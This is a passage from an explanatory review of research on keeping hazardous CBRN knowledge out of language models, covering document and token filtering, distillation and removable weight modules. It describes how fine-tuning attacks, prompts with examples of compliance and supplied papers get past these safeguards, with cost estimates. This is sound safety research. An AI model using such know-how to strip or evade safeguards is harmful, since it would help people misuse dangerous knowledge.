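Another approach is distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. If the teacher's outputs no longer reveal the hazardous knowledge, the student has little opportunity to learn it. The student also starts from fresh weights, so it doesn't inherit anything hidden in the teacher's. According to O'Brien and colleagues, Lee and others (2025) achieved lasting suppression this way. Their students had at most 500 million parameters and their attacks ran for up to 500 steps, so the result is a proof of concept. Distillation also takes much more work than ordinary unlearning, because the developer has to train the student.

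In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with suppression during pretraining. They trained models of up to a billion parameters and used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. First they removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on a sample of the removed documents, to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They compared this method with filtering alone and with RMU applied to the finished filtered model.

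The researchers measured a model's resistance by fine-tuning it on text from PubMed, a public database of biomedical literature, until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model did. They reported how much text this took, in millions of tokens.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
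| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression during pretraining increased the fine-tuning needed to recover the knowledge about twentyfold, while RMU increased it by about half. Before the attack, RMU had made that model worse at medical questions than suppression had. Here too, a good score before an attack was a poor guide to how long a safeguard would last. With suppression, the largest model did somewhat worse on biology, a neighbouring subject, than with filtering alone, but its prediction of general text barely changed.

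The first column shows that after filtering alone, the largest model needed only about 100,000 tokens to catch up, roughly the length of 16 papers from the WMDP collection. The filtered models in the EleutherAI experiment withstood thousands of times as much. One likely reason is that the two studies measured different things. Much of what makes PubMed text predictable is its style and vocabulary, which a model can pick up quickly, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of specific facts. Glarou and Jaggi also measured recovery against an unfiltered model that had not been fine-tuned on PubMed, so the filtered model could make up for missing knowledge by adapting to the style. No single token count can describe a filter's tamper resistance for every subject and test.

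### The $50 objection

The main objection to the claim of tamper resistance is that even the longest attack on the filtered models was cheap. O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 AI chips. Maiwald and colleagues interpret this as the total for all four runs and estimate that one run adjusting all the weights would need close to 10 chip-hours, which would cost about $50 at $5 per chip-hour.

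Rough arithmetic gives a similar result. If fine-tuning takes the same 8.32 operations per parameter per token as the team's pretraining did, the attack needs

8.32 × (6.86 × 10⁹) × (3.05 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations,

or a little under nine hours at the speed the team reached on each chip in pretraining. The attack processes about one eighteen-hundredth as many tokens as the original training. An attacker might need several attempts to find good settings, but even ten full runs would cost only about $500.

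O'Brien and colleagues largely accept the point. They write that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good text. Because WMDP cost more than $200,000, they infer that a suitable collection for fine-tuning might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need a lot of expert help. They add that truly dangerous material could be much harder to collect than proxy knowledge, because fewer people have the expertise to select it.

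Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that their $50 estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable collection. They also note that some people may lack the skill to fine-tune a language model.

However, the $200,000 figure is a poor guide to an attacker's costs because it includes writing thousands of exam questions and having experts check them, which an attacker can do without. Researchers have to apply for access to the WMDP collection, but its papers were selected from PubMed, and many of them are open to anyone. Much of the expense comes from identifying the relevant papers, and language models have become good at sorting documents by subject. For some kinds of model, finding data is hardly a problem. Maiwald and colleagues undid a filter on protein models for less than $80, using a type of sequence data that is mostly public, though they caution that other types of data may be harder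 to find.

The test with the removed documents gives the reply some support. A classifier had selected those documents from ordinary web and scientific sources, and they still worked less well than the experts' collection. But the experts' collection may have worked better partly because it included the sources of the exam questions. A real attacker doesn't need to pass WMDP-Bio and would look for text on one particular project, which could mean far fewer documents, or documents that nobody has published. O'Brien and colleagues say it is not well understood how the success of an attack depends on the effort spent on such a collection, and none of these studies measures this.

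Filtering therefore seems most useful against people who have a model and some computing power but little idea which papers to fine-tune it on. It offers much less protection against a trained virologist, who could choose the papers but also has less need of the model.

### When the information is in the prompt

An attacker who has the right paper may not need to fine-tune the model. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the WMDP collection. Each question was supposed to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The models answered each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt.

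The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, but did nearly as well as the comparison model when given the abstract. The small remaining difference may reflect background knowledge that helps in understanding a paper.

This is a serious limit because many current systems include search tools that automatically add text to the prompt. Filtering keeps a model from learning certain facts but leaves its ability to read, and a model that could not use a biology paper in its prompt would be of little use to biologists. The test was easy, though, because the answer was always in the passage and nothing in the prompt was irrelevant or contradictory. It shows that filtered models can look up a fact, which is much easier than finding twenty papers, noticing where they disagree and turning them into a plan.

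O'Brien and colleagues offer a partial defence in a footnote, arguing that if a search tool can find the hazardous information, a person could use it directly, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing for simple look-ups. It is weaker for people who could find a technical paper but not understand it, because a model can explain the paper to them.

Circuit breaking reacts to the topic itself, wherever the information comes from, so filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given a passage that contained the answer. The combination also worked better than filtering alone against prompts with solved examples and against disturbed activations, and may have been slightly better against fine-tuning. Anyone with the weights can still remove the circuit breaking, and no defence the team tested withstood a combination of attacks.

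The same limit could be an advantage for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. The provider would then not need a second model. The experiment only partly supports this idea, because it used single abstracts and did not test the kind of work such researchers do.

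### Facts and willingness

Filtering has worked much less well against other kinds of harm. Maini and colleagues (2025) and Li and others (2025), a different team from the one behind WMDP, trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues report that both groups found some prompt attacks worked better on the filtered models than on unfiltered ones, even after safety training. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

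O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on two of Maini and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter models, one trained on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Both had been fine-tuned as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 250 harmful requests on compliance, correctness and specificity. In the results below, a higher score means a more harmful answer. The last two columns cover training on 3,900 examples of harmful compliance.

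| Model | No attack | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning of all weights | Fine-tuning of a few added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Filtered | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Unfiltered with circuit breaking | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Filtered with circuit breaking | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The filtered model behaved perfectly when nobody attacked it. A prompt with examples of compliance raised its harmfulness score to 0.85, well above the unfiltered model's, and fine-tuning made the two models almost equally harmful. With circuit breaking added, the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one under every attack in the table. But when latent adversarial training was also added, the filtered model did worse under the prompt attack, scoring 0.70 against 0.09 for the unfiltered model. Filtering had no consistent benefit across these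 variants.

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast with their biology results by distinguishing knowledge from propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. A model can learn the outcome of a particular virology experiment only from the few documents that report it, and can't infer it from a general command of English. Being rude or agreeing to a request takes no special information. A model trained on millions of ordinary conversations has already learned how people insult each other and say yes, so a few examples are enough to bring out the behaviour the user wants.

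This account fits the evidence, but the researchers present it as speculation. The comparison behind it is not clean, because the biology and toxicity models differed in size, training data, filter and what the researchers wanted to prevent. A better test would filter both kinds of text from the training data of otherwise identical models and attack them in the same way. The grading also mixed correctness with compliance, since either one raised an answer's score.

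If the distinction holds, a biology filter can't replace refusal training. A filtered assistant without refusal training might agree to help with a weapon and then give vague or wrong advice. Refusal training would stop it from agreeing unless someone removed that training, and that person would still have to supply the missing biology.

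## Anthropic's test of filtering weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues, describes an experiment that Anthropic published on 19 August 2025. Anthropic used a classifier to score every document in the pretraining data for harmfulness, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The filter targeted text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, whereas the EleutherAI filter covered only biology.

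Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it has less reason than an open-weight developer to worry about outsiders fine-tuning its models. It said it was motivated by its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities that commits it to limiting the spread of harmful information by its models. Like O'Brien's team, Chen and colleagues chose filtering because unlearning methods tended to leave some of the knowledge behind or damage other abilities.

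### Ways of scoring a document

The most expensive classifiers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large Anthropic model of the time. In the "prompted" version, Sonnet received a document and a "constitution", a written set of rules about CBRN content, and flagged the document if it broke the rules. The team tried two constitutions that focused on different aspects of the subject.

The "fine-tuned" classifier used a model much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, itself one of Anthropic's smaller models, so it needed little enough compute to run on an entire pretraining collection. The team trained it on examples labelled harmful or harmless instead of giving it a description of the difference.

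Another method compares how well two models predict the same document. One is an ordinary model and the other, the "canary model", specialises in harmful CBRN text. The comparison uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. Both models should predict a cake recipe about equally well. The canary model should have a much lower perplexity on text that resembles its specialty, so a large gap between the two suggests that the document is harmful. The team made canary models in two ways, by fine-tuning on harmful documents and by putting such documents in the prompt of a "helpful-only" model, one without refusal training. These also relied on Sonnet and were correspondingly expensive.

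FastText, an older and much simpler technique, classifies a document by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, after learning from labelled examples which of them go with harmful text. It uses orders of magnitude less compute than even the small language model. But it has little access to context, and a safety warning can share many word pairs with a set of instructions.

Name matching takes the least compute of the team's methods. The team listed CBRN-related names that call for extra caution and scored each document by how often those names appeared relative to its length. EleutherAI's blocklist also matches listed terms, but it counts them without adjusting for document length.

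### What the F1 scores measured

Chen and colleagues compared most of these classifiers by their F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that really are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1 score. For example, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) puts the precision of EleutherAI's biology filter at 44% and its recall at 98%. Its F1 is only 0.61, because more than half of what it flags is harmless.

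The prompted classifier had the highest F1 score, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. The team left name matching out of this comparison because it is meant to catch only some kinds of harm.

These scores were measured on synthetic documents because the team had no labelled ones. Sonnet wrote the harmless documents by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, and a helpful-only version of Sonnet wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP. The test was probably too easy, because the two groups differed in subject as well as harmfulness, and all the documents were tidy answers to exam questions. The prompted classifier also scored text written by a version of the same model, which may have improved its results.

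Another difficulty is that harmful documents are rare in real pretraining data, so an F1 score from a synthetic test is a poor guide to how well a filter will work on the web. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier catches 94% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 6% of harmless ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.94. In a million web pages of which 1,000 are harmful, it would correctly flag 940 and wrongly flag about 60,000, so its precision would be under 2%. Raising the threshold for flagging a page would reduce the false alarms but let more harmful pages through.

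The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information it wanted to remove. This is some evidence that the classifiers didn't flag large numbers of harmless documents, but it doesn't show how many harmful ones they missed.

### The second step that made the filter worse

Running Sonnet on every document would have cost too much, so the team scanned the whole collection with the fine-tuned classifier. They then tested whether adding the prompted classifier as a second step, or name matching in parallel, would improve it.

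Name matching brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most of the documents containing those names. The prompted classifier did worse as a second step, even though it had ranked first on the synthetic documents. Models trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic ones for the ranking to carry over. They also suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt and that a model learns finer distinctions better from labelled examples.

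Both explanations are plausible, and how the two steps were combined may also have contributed. If Sonnet reviewed only documents the first classifier had flagged, as the term "2-step" suggests, it could clear documents but not flag new ones. Clearing too many would explain why the filter stopped working. It would not explain why scores rose above the unfiltered level, but that rise may be noise. If both accuracies had an error of ±0.4 points, as in the main result below, the ratio between two equally good models would have an error of about 6.5%.

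The team chose the fine-tuned classifier alone. It could only find out that the second step was harmful by training models on the filtered data, which takes far more compute than calculating F1 scores. Similarly, in the EleutherAI experiments, adding a classifier to the blocklist made the filter more selective but did not clearly reduce the model's hazardous knowledge further.

### A third of a small margin

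Chen and colleagues measured the filter's effect by training models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. They built the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both sets had the same number of examples.

Their main result is for what they call a medium model size. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. They report results as the share of the margin above chance that survives filtering:

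relative score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

The filter therefore removed a third of the margin, which is the 33% reduction Anthropic reports. The absolute drop is 2.9 percentage points, or about one question in 34.

Chen and colleagues report each accuracy with an error of ±0.4 points but do not define that error. It looks too small to be the sampling error of one model answering each question once. At an accuracy of 33.7% on n questions, the sampling error would be √(0.337 × 0.663 / n). That is about 0.8 points for the 3,668 questions in the published version of Li and colleagues' benchmark, or about 1.2 points if the team used only the biology and chemistry questions. The ±0.4 may reflect averaging over several runs or prompts.

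If the two errors are independent standard errors, the uncertainty in the relative score is

(5.8 / 8.7) × √((0.4 / 8.7)² + (0.4 / 5.8)²) ≈ 0.055.

The reduction is then about 33%, with a standard error of about 6 points and a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 44%. The effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain. The interval would be wider if the ±0.4 excludes the error from using a limited number of questions, although some of that error cancels because both models answered the same ones.

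The unfiltered model's small margin over random guessing matters more than the error bars, because it means the model knew very little of this material. After a correction for lucky guesses, its 33.7% corresponds to knowing about 12% of the answers, and the filtered model's 30.8% to knowing about 8%. For comparison, Li and colleagues measured 65.5% on the biology questions for Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter open-weight model from 2023, and EleutherAI's deliberately undertrained comparison model scored 52.8%. Some of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point margin could come from exam technique, which a filter would not remove.

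A developer can't tell from a drop from 12% to 8% whether the same filter would also cut the margin by a third for a model that answers most of the questions correctly. Such a model will have trained on far more text, and the same fact may appear in many of those documents, some of which the filter would miss. The model may also be better at working out an answer from related facts.

### Why the filter did not remove more

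Some relevant documents probably got past the classifier, and many others may have contained only a sentence or two of harmful material. The choice of test may also have hidden part of the effect. WMDP tests knowledge that is a precursor to dangerous knowledge or closely related to it, while Anthropic's filter targeted harmful CBRN content. If the filter was precise, it would have left in a lot of legitimate virology and chemistry that helps with WMDP, so it could have removed the worst material without changing the score much. EleutherAI, by contrast, built its filter from the papers that the WMDP team had used to write the biology questions.

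There is some evidence that WMDP tracks more dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish, and tested two models on them before and after unlearning. Each time, accuracy was similar on the private and public questions. However, their unlearning method targeted the broad subject area, so it would be expected to lower both scores. A filter aimed at the most hazardous documents might lower accuracy more on the private questions than on the public ones, and Chen and colleagues used no such private set.

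WMDP also has no radiological or nuclear questions, so although the experiment filtered text about all four kinds of weapon, it measured the effect for at most two.

### Effects on science, mathematics, code and prose

The team tested five harmless abilities. It used multiple-choice accuracy for MMLU as a whole and for MMLU's chemistry and biology questions, which it reported separately as natural science, and it also tested mathematics. For code and prose it measured perplexity. Because a lower perplexity is better, it converted the results with

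relative score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering).

A model whose perplexity rose by 2% would score 0.98, and a model that filtering had not affected would score 1.

Natural science was the ability most at risk from an aggressive filter, because harmless chemistry and biology are the subjects closest to the material being filtered out. Lowering the filter's threshold removes more harmful text but also more harmless science. Chen and colleagues trained models at several thresholds and plotted CBRN scores against each of the five abilities.

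Filtering did not seem to hurt natural science, general MMLU, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisier, with losses at some thresholds and gains at others. At the threshold behind the main result, 0.939, none of the five fell significantly. (EleutherAI's classifier used a threshold of about 0.01, but the two numbers can't be compared, because each depends on how its classifier assigns scores.)

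The lack of a significant drop does not rule out a small one. The CBRN effect itself was only 2.9 points, so a loss of about a point in natural science might easily have gone unnoticed. The team also appears to have picked the threshold using the same test results it reported. When a setting is chosen from several because it scored well, luck usually accounts for some of its advantage, so a repeat on fresh questions would probably look a little worse. The general pattern did not depend on a single threshold, which gives some reassurance.

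### Comparison with the open experiments

Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune their filtered models on harmful text or give them harmful information in the prompt. They say future work should measure how much of the lost capability each method could restore, and they cite O'Brien and colleagues, who had just published tests of both.

| | EleutherAI and UK AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Biology | All four CBRN areas |
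| Model size | 6.9 billion parameters | "Medium" |
| Filter | Keyword list, with a classifier for flagged documents in some versions | Small fine-tuned language model on every document |
| Accuracy without filtering | 52.8% (WMDP-Bio) | 33.7% (WMDP) |
| Accuracy with filtering | 39.9% and 41.2% | 30.8% |
| Share of margin above chance removed | 46% and 42% | 33% |
| Fine-tuning attack | Up to 10,000 steps | Not tested |
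| Information in the prompt | Tested | Not tested |
| Models | Public | Private |

The two EleutherAI figures are for the Strong and Weak Filters on the full multiple-choice test. By Anthropic's measure, those filters removed a somewhat larger share of a margin that was more than three times as large as Anthropic's. The difference in percentage is not enormous, though, and the teams used different questions, models and training data. Anthropic's result is best read as modest support from a second laboratory for the claim that filtering lowers hazardous knowledge with little loss of other abilities, and it provides no evidence on tamper resistance.

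The missing prompt test is probably the more important gap for a company that keeps its weights private. Its customers can't fine-tune the weights on their own machines, but they can paste in a paper or let the model search the web. Fine-tuning would matter mainly if someone stole the weights or the company sold fine-tuning as a service.

Chen and colleagues also suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its overseers or sabotage their work. This could make models less able, and perhaps less inclined, to do so, but they did not test it. The weak results of filtering for toxic text are a reason for caution about whether it would make models less inclined.

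### Later tests of fine-tuning and labelling errors

Two later studies co-written by Anthropic researchers did fine-tune filtered models. In one, Shilov and colleagues trained models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with all of biology as the knowledge to remove. A weak filter removed the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then fine-tuned the models on biology until the models predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. This took 85 million tokens with the weak filter and 92 million with the strict one, compared with 13 million for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method.

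*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a project of the company AE Studio with Anthropic, tested models of 800 million parameters on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. Filtered models again resisted malicious fine-tuning well, while a model treated with an unlearning method called MaxEnt recovered almost to the level of the unfiltered model. Both studies found, as O'Brien and colleagues did, that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning. However, both used small models and measured how well a model predicts text in a subject, not how well it answers questions about it. Neither repeated the attack on the models from the 2025 experiment.

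Shilov and colleagues' main concern with filtering was that a document the classifier misses goes into training like any other. To demonstrate this, they used children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep a model from learning Spanish, deliberately leaving some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. The model's Spanish improved quickly once even a small share of these stories got past the filter.

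Their alternative keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a small group of weights reserved for the forget domain. Text labelled as belonging to that domain changes only the reserved weights. For some of the text labelled as harmless, they switch those weights off so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

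This helps with missed documents because an unlabelled Spanish story mostly changes the weights that already handle Spanish, which the developer later deletes. When some labels were wrong, the method removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, but left its English somewhat worse. In the Wikipedia experiment, it slowed learning of general knowledge by about 6%, and undoing the removal took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as for the strict filter.

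Roland and colleagues built a related method, GRAM, which adds a separate removable module for each hazardous subject. Most of their experiments tested whether one GRAM model could replace several filtered models when all the training data was correctly labelled. In one further test, they removed the labels from half of the data at random, and GRAM removed more of the targeted knowledge than filtering did. But a real classifier's errors follow patterns. For instance, it might consistently miss lecture transcripts or foreign-language papers. Roland and colleagues leave open how well GRAM would work with such errors.

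In *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, Anthropic looks back on its 2025 experiment and calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wants to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else has to train two models. With GRAM, the developer trains one model and deletes the virology module from the public copy. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure that it ever will. It also warns that some hazardous abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor removable modules could separate them cleanly.

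## Filtering single words, and what happens as models grow

The EleutherAI and Anthropic filters keep or remove whole documents, which is crude for a page about growing vegetables indoors that has one sentence on salmonella. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. Neil Rathi was at Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, the first author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on the language model GPT-2, was an independent researcher.

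GPT-2 picked up some basic French from training on English pages, a few of which quoted a line or two of French, which is one reason to think that short passages matter. A filter that sorted pages by language would have let all of those pages through.

### Marking and hiding tokens

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the forget domain, the subject to be filtered out. Of the subjects they wanted the models to retain, biology was the closest to medicine. Their definition of medicine includes diagnosis, treatment, virology and immunology, but not public health or psychiatry.

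There was no large set of text with every medical token marked, so the researchers made one. They started with a sparse autoencoder built for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. Claude models described each feature and picked out the medical ones, and about 600 remained after a quality check. The researchers labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated any of them at all, so that all of "insert the catheter" is labelled and not just the last word.

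Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining collection would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford used these labels to train a much smaller classifier. It reads the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" can mean a pathogen or a malicious program. Its F1 score on web pages was 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a classifier based on ModernBERT-Large, the model EleutherAI used for its document classifier.

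They tried two ways of using the marks in training. With loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the text given to the model, but the training software doesn't score the model's predictions of them. With removal, the software also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, which hides more from the model but leaves gaps in the sentences.

Both methods keep a lot of harmless text. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the training documents, while a document-level classifier flagged only 18% of them. A document filter would leave some medical text in well over half of the collection. It would also remove a lot of non-medical text, since only about half of the tokens in the flagged documents were medical.

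To compare the two approaches, Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with filters that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. When both approaches made the models worse at predicting medical text by the same amount, token filtering did less harm to their ability to predict biology papers.

### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford also trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a "compute slowdown". The measure starts from a model's loss on medical text, which is the average of −log p over the tokens and falls as predictions improve. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss:

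slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered, same medical loss).

For the largest model, token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, and document filtering gave about 30.

Rough arithmetic makes these numbers easier to picture. The models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest saw about 36 billion. By the 6 × P × D estimate, its training took

6 × (1.8 × 10⁹) × (3.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations.

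Dividing by 7,000 gives 5.6 × 10¹⁶. An unfiltered model with P parameters and 20P tokens takes 120P² operations, so this amount pays for

P = √(5.6 × 10¹⁶ / 120) ≈ 22 million parameters.

On medical text, the filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model about one-eightieth its size. By the same calculation, the document-filtered model did about as well as an ordinary model with about 330 million parameters.

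The 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extrapolating beyond the measured curve, because a model of 22 million parameters is smaller than any in the published series. The measure also turns moderate differences in loss into very large ratios, because loss falls slowly as computation grows. If loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05), for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 56% higher.

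Tests of the models' abilities support the same conclusion. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored near chance on questions from Indian and American medical exams but did not do noticeably worse outside biology and medicine. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

### Fine-tuning, refusals and labelling errors

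The slowdown applies to a model that keeps training on filtered text. An attacker who has medical text needs far less computation to close the gap. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model, and did the same with an unfiltered model treated with RMU. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masked model 3 times as many, and the model with medical tokens removed 13 times as many.

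By those figures, token removal was almost nine times as hard to undo as document filtering. Glarou and Jaggi tested the same two methods independently and found a smaller advantage. In their model of about a billion parameters, undoing token removal took 230,000 tokens of medical text, compared with 100,000 for document filtering. The two studies used different model sizes, optimisers and filter settings, any of which could explain the difference. Token removal was harder to undo in both studies, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

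Filtering toxic text had raised a worry that models can't learn to refuse requests about things they know nothing about. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more of the ordinary ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford suspect that refusing whenever unfamiliar words appear is easier to learn than judging whether familiar words are being used offensively. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer probably couldn't teach them a separate rule for each.

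Token filtering still depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. Lowering the threshold for marking a token can make up for a weak classifier, though the model then learns other material somewhat less well. Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective, another reason not to leave filtering to the annealing stage.

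### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

The removable-weights methods of Shilov and colleagues and Roland and colleagues take a different approach to labelling errors. Both build on an idea from Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*. In ordinary training, the software calculates a gradient gᵢ for each weight wᵢ, which indicates how changing that weight would affect the prediction error. In its simplest form, gradient routing multiplies the resulting update by a mask that depends on the training text x:

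change in wᵢ = −η × mᵢ(x) × gᵢ,

where η sets the size of the step. If mᵢ(x) is 0, the text has no effect on that weight. A developer can set the mask so that virology papers change only a reserved group of weights, then delete that group before release.

Cloud and colleagues masked the signals that pass backwards between layers. Shilov and colleagues masked the weight updates themselves, as in the formula. Masking the updates disturbed the rest of the training less and let less of the unwanted knowledge into the other weights. In their test with English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues reserved only about 3% of the units in each layer for Spanish.

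They also measured how much Spanish leaked into the other weights when some of the Spanish stories had no label. In one run, the unlabelled stories contained 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, so

leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model trains normally on whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. Leakage was lower in larger models, but all the models were tiny, ranging from 8 million to 64 million parameters. English and Spanish are also much easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary virology.

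Roland and colleagues found a smaller advantage with realistic subjects. They scored each model by its compute ratio, the fraction of the ordinary model's training after which that model predicted a subject equally well. A ratio of 1 means no loss of knowledge, and a lower ratio on the forget domain means better removal. With half of the labels missing, the ratio on the forget domains was 0.85 for filtering and 0.60 for their method, GRAM. Even GRAM, then, left the model with what an ordinary one learns in 60% of its training. (These ratios can't be converted into Rathi and Radford's slowdowns, because they come from the course of a single training run and not from a series of models of different sizes.)

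Deleting weights after training also gives a developer two models from one run, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for the public. With GRAM, the developer can switch the modules for the four subjects on or off separately, for a total of 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Data filtering would require a separate training run for each combination. Performance on virology held up when all four modules were on, although the team had never trained the model that way.

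A company that keeps its weights private could switch a module off for most customers. In an open-weight release, it would have to delete the module, because anyone with the weights could switch it back on.

An alternative that looks cheaper is to train one filtered model and fine-tune a small add-on for each sensitive subject. Roland and colleagues found that this worked about as well as GRAM when the labels were correct and only one add-on was used at a time. But combining several add-ons generally made the model worse, and when half of the labels were missing, the add-ons were no better than filtering.

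### Larger models fall further behind

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown from both kinds of filtering grew with model size. Roland and colleagues saw the same trend in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Their scaling test removed three subjects but kept virology, so it provides little direct evidence about biological weapons. With data filtering, larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size at predicting text on the removed subjects, while performance on the subjects they were meant to keep hardly changed. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size.

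Roland and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A small model improves on nuclear physics papers mostly by learning English and the general style of scientific writing, which it can learn from other text. A larger model has already learned these, so more of its further improvement comes from learning the physics, and a filtered model misses that improvement.

The trend is less obvious in other measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions. For document filtering, the increase was about the same at 113 million parameters as at a billion. This can still be consistent with the growing slowdown. Each further reduction in loss takes more computation in a larger model, so a constant gap in loss can mean a growing gap in computation.

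### The cost of catching up

Larger models also needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to undo the filter. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, put the fine-tuning in Rathi and Radford's experiments at under 0.2% of the pretraining tokens, or at most about 70 million tokens for the 1.8-billion-parameter model.

Larger models pretrain on more text, so an attack can use a smaller share of pretraining without using fewer tokens or less computation. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with document filtering, the smallest model pretrained on about 2.3 billion tokens and the largest on about 20.6 billion. Undoing the filter took 130,000 tokens in the smallest and 100,000 in the largest. The amount needed fell about twelvefold as a share of pretraining and by roughly a quarter in tokens, but it rose about sevenfold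 in computation, because a larger model needs more operations per token. By any of these measures, undoing the filter still took very little training. In protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that even the share of pretraining tokens needed rose with model size.

Roland and colleagues reported that larger filtered models resisted fine-tuning better, but they fine-tuned every model on the same amount of data, about half a million tokens per subject. That is a smaller attack relative to a larger model's training. Their results show that a fixed amount of data helps an attacker less as models grow, which matters if attackers are short of data.

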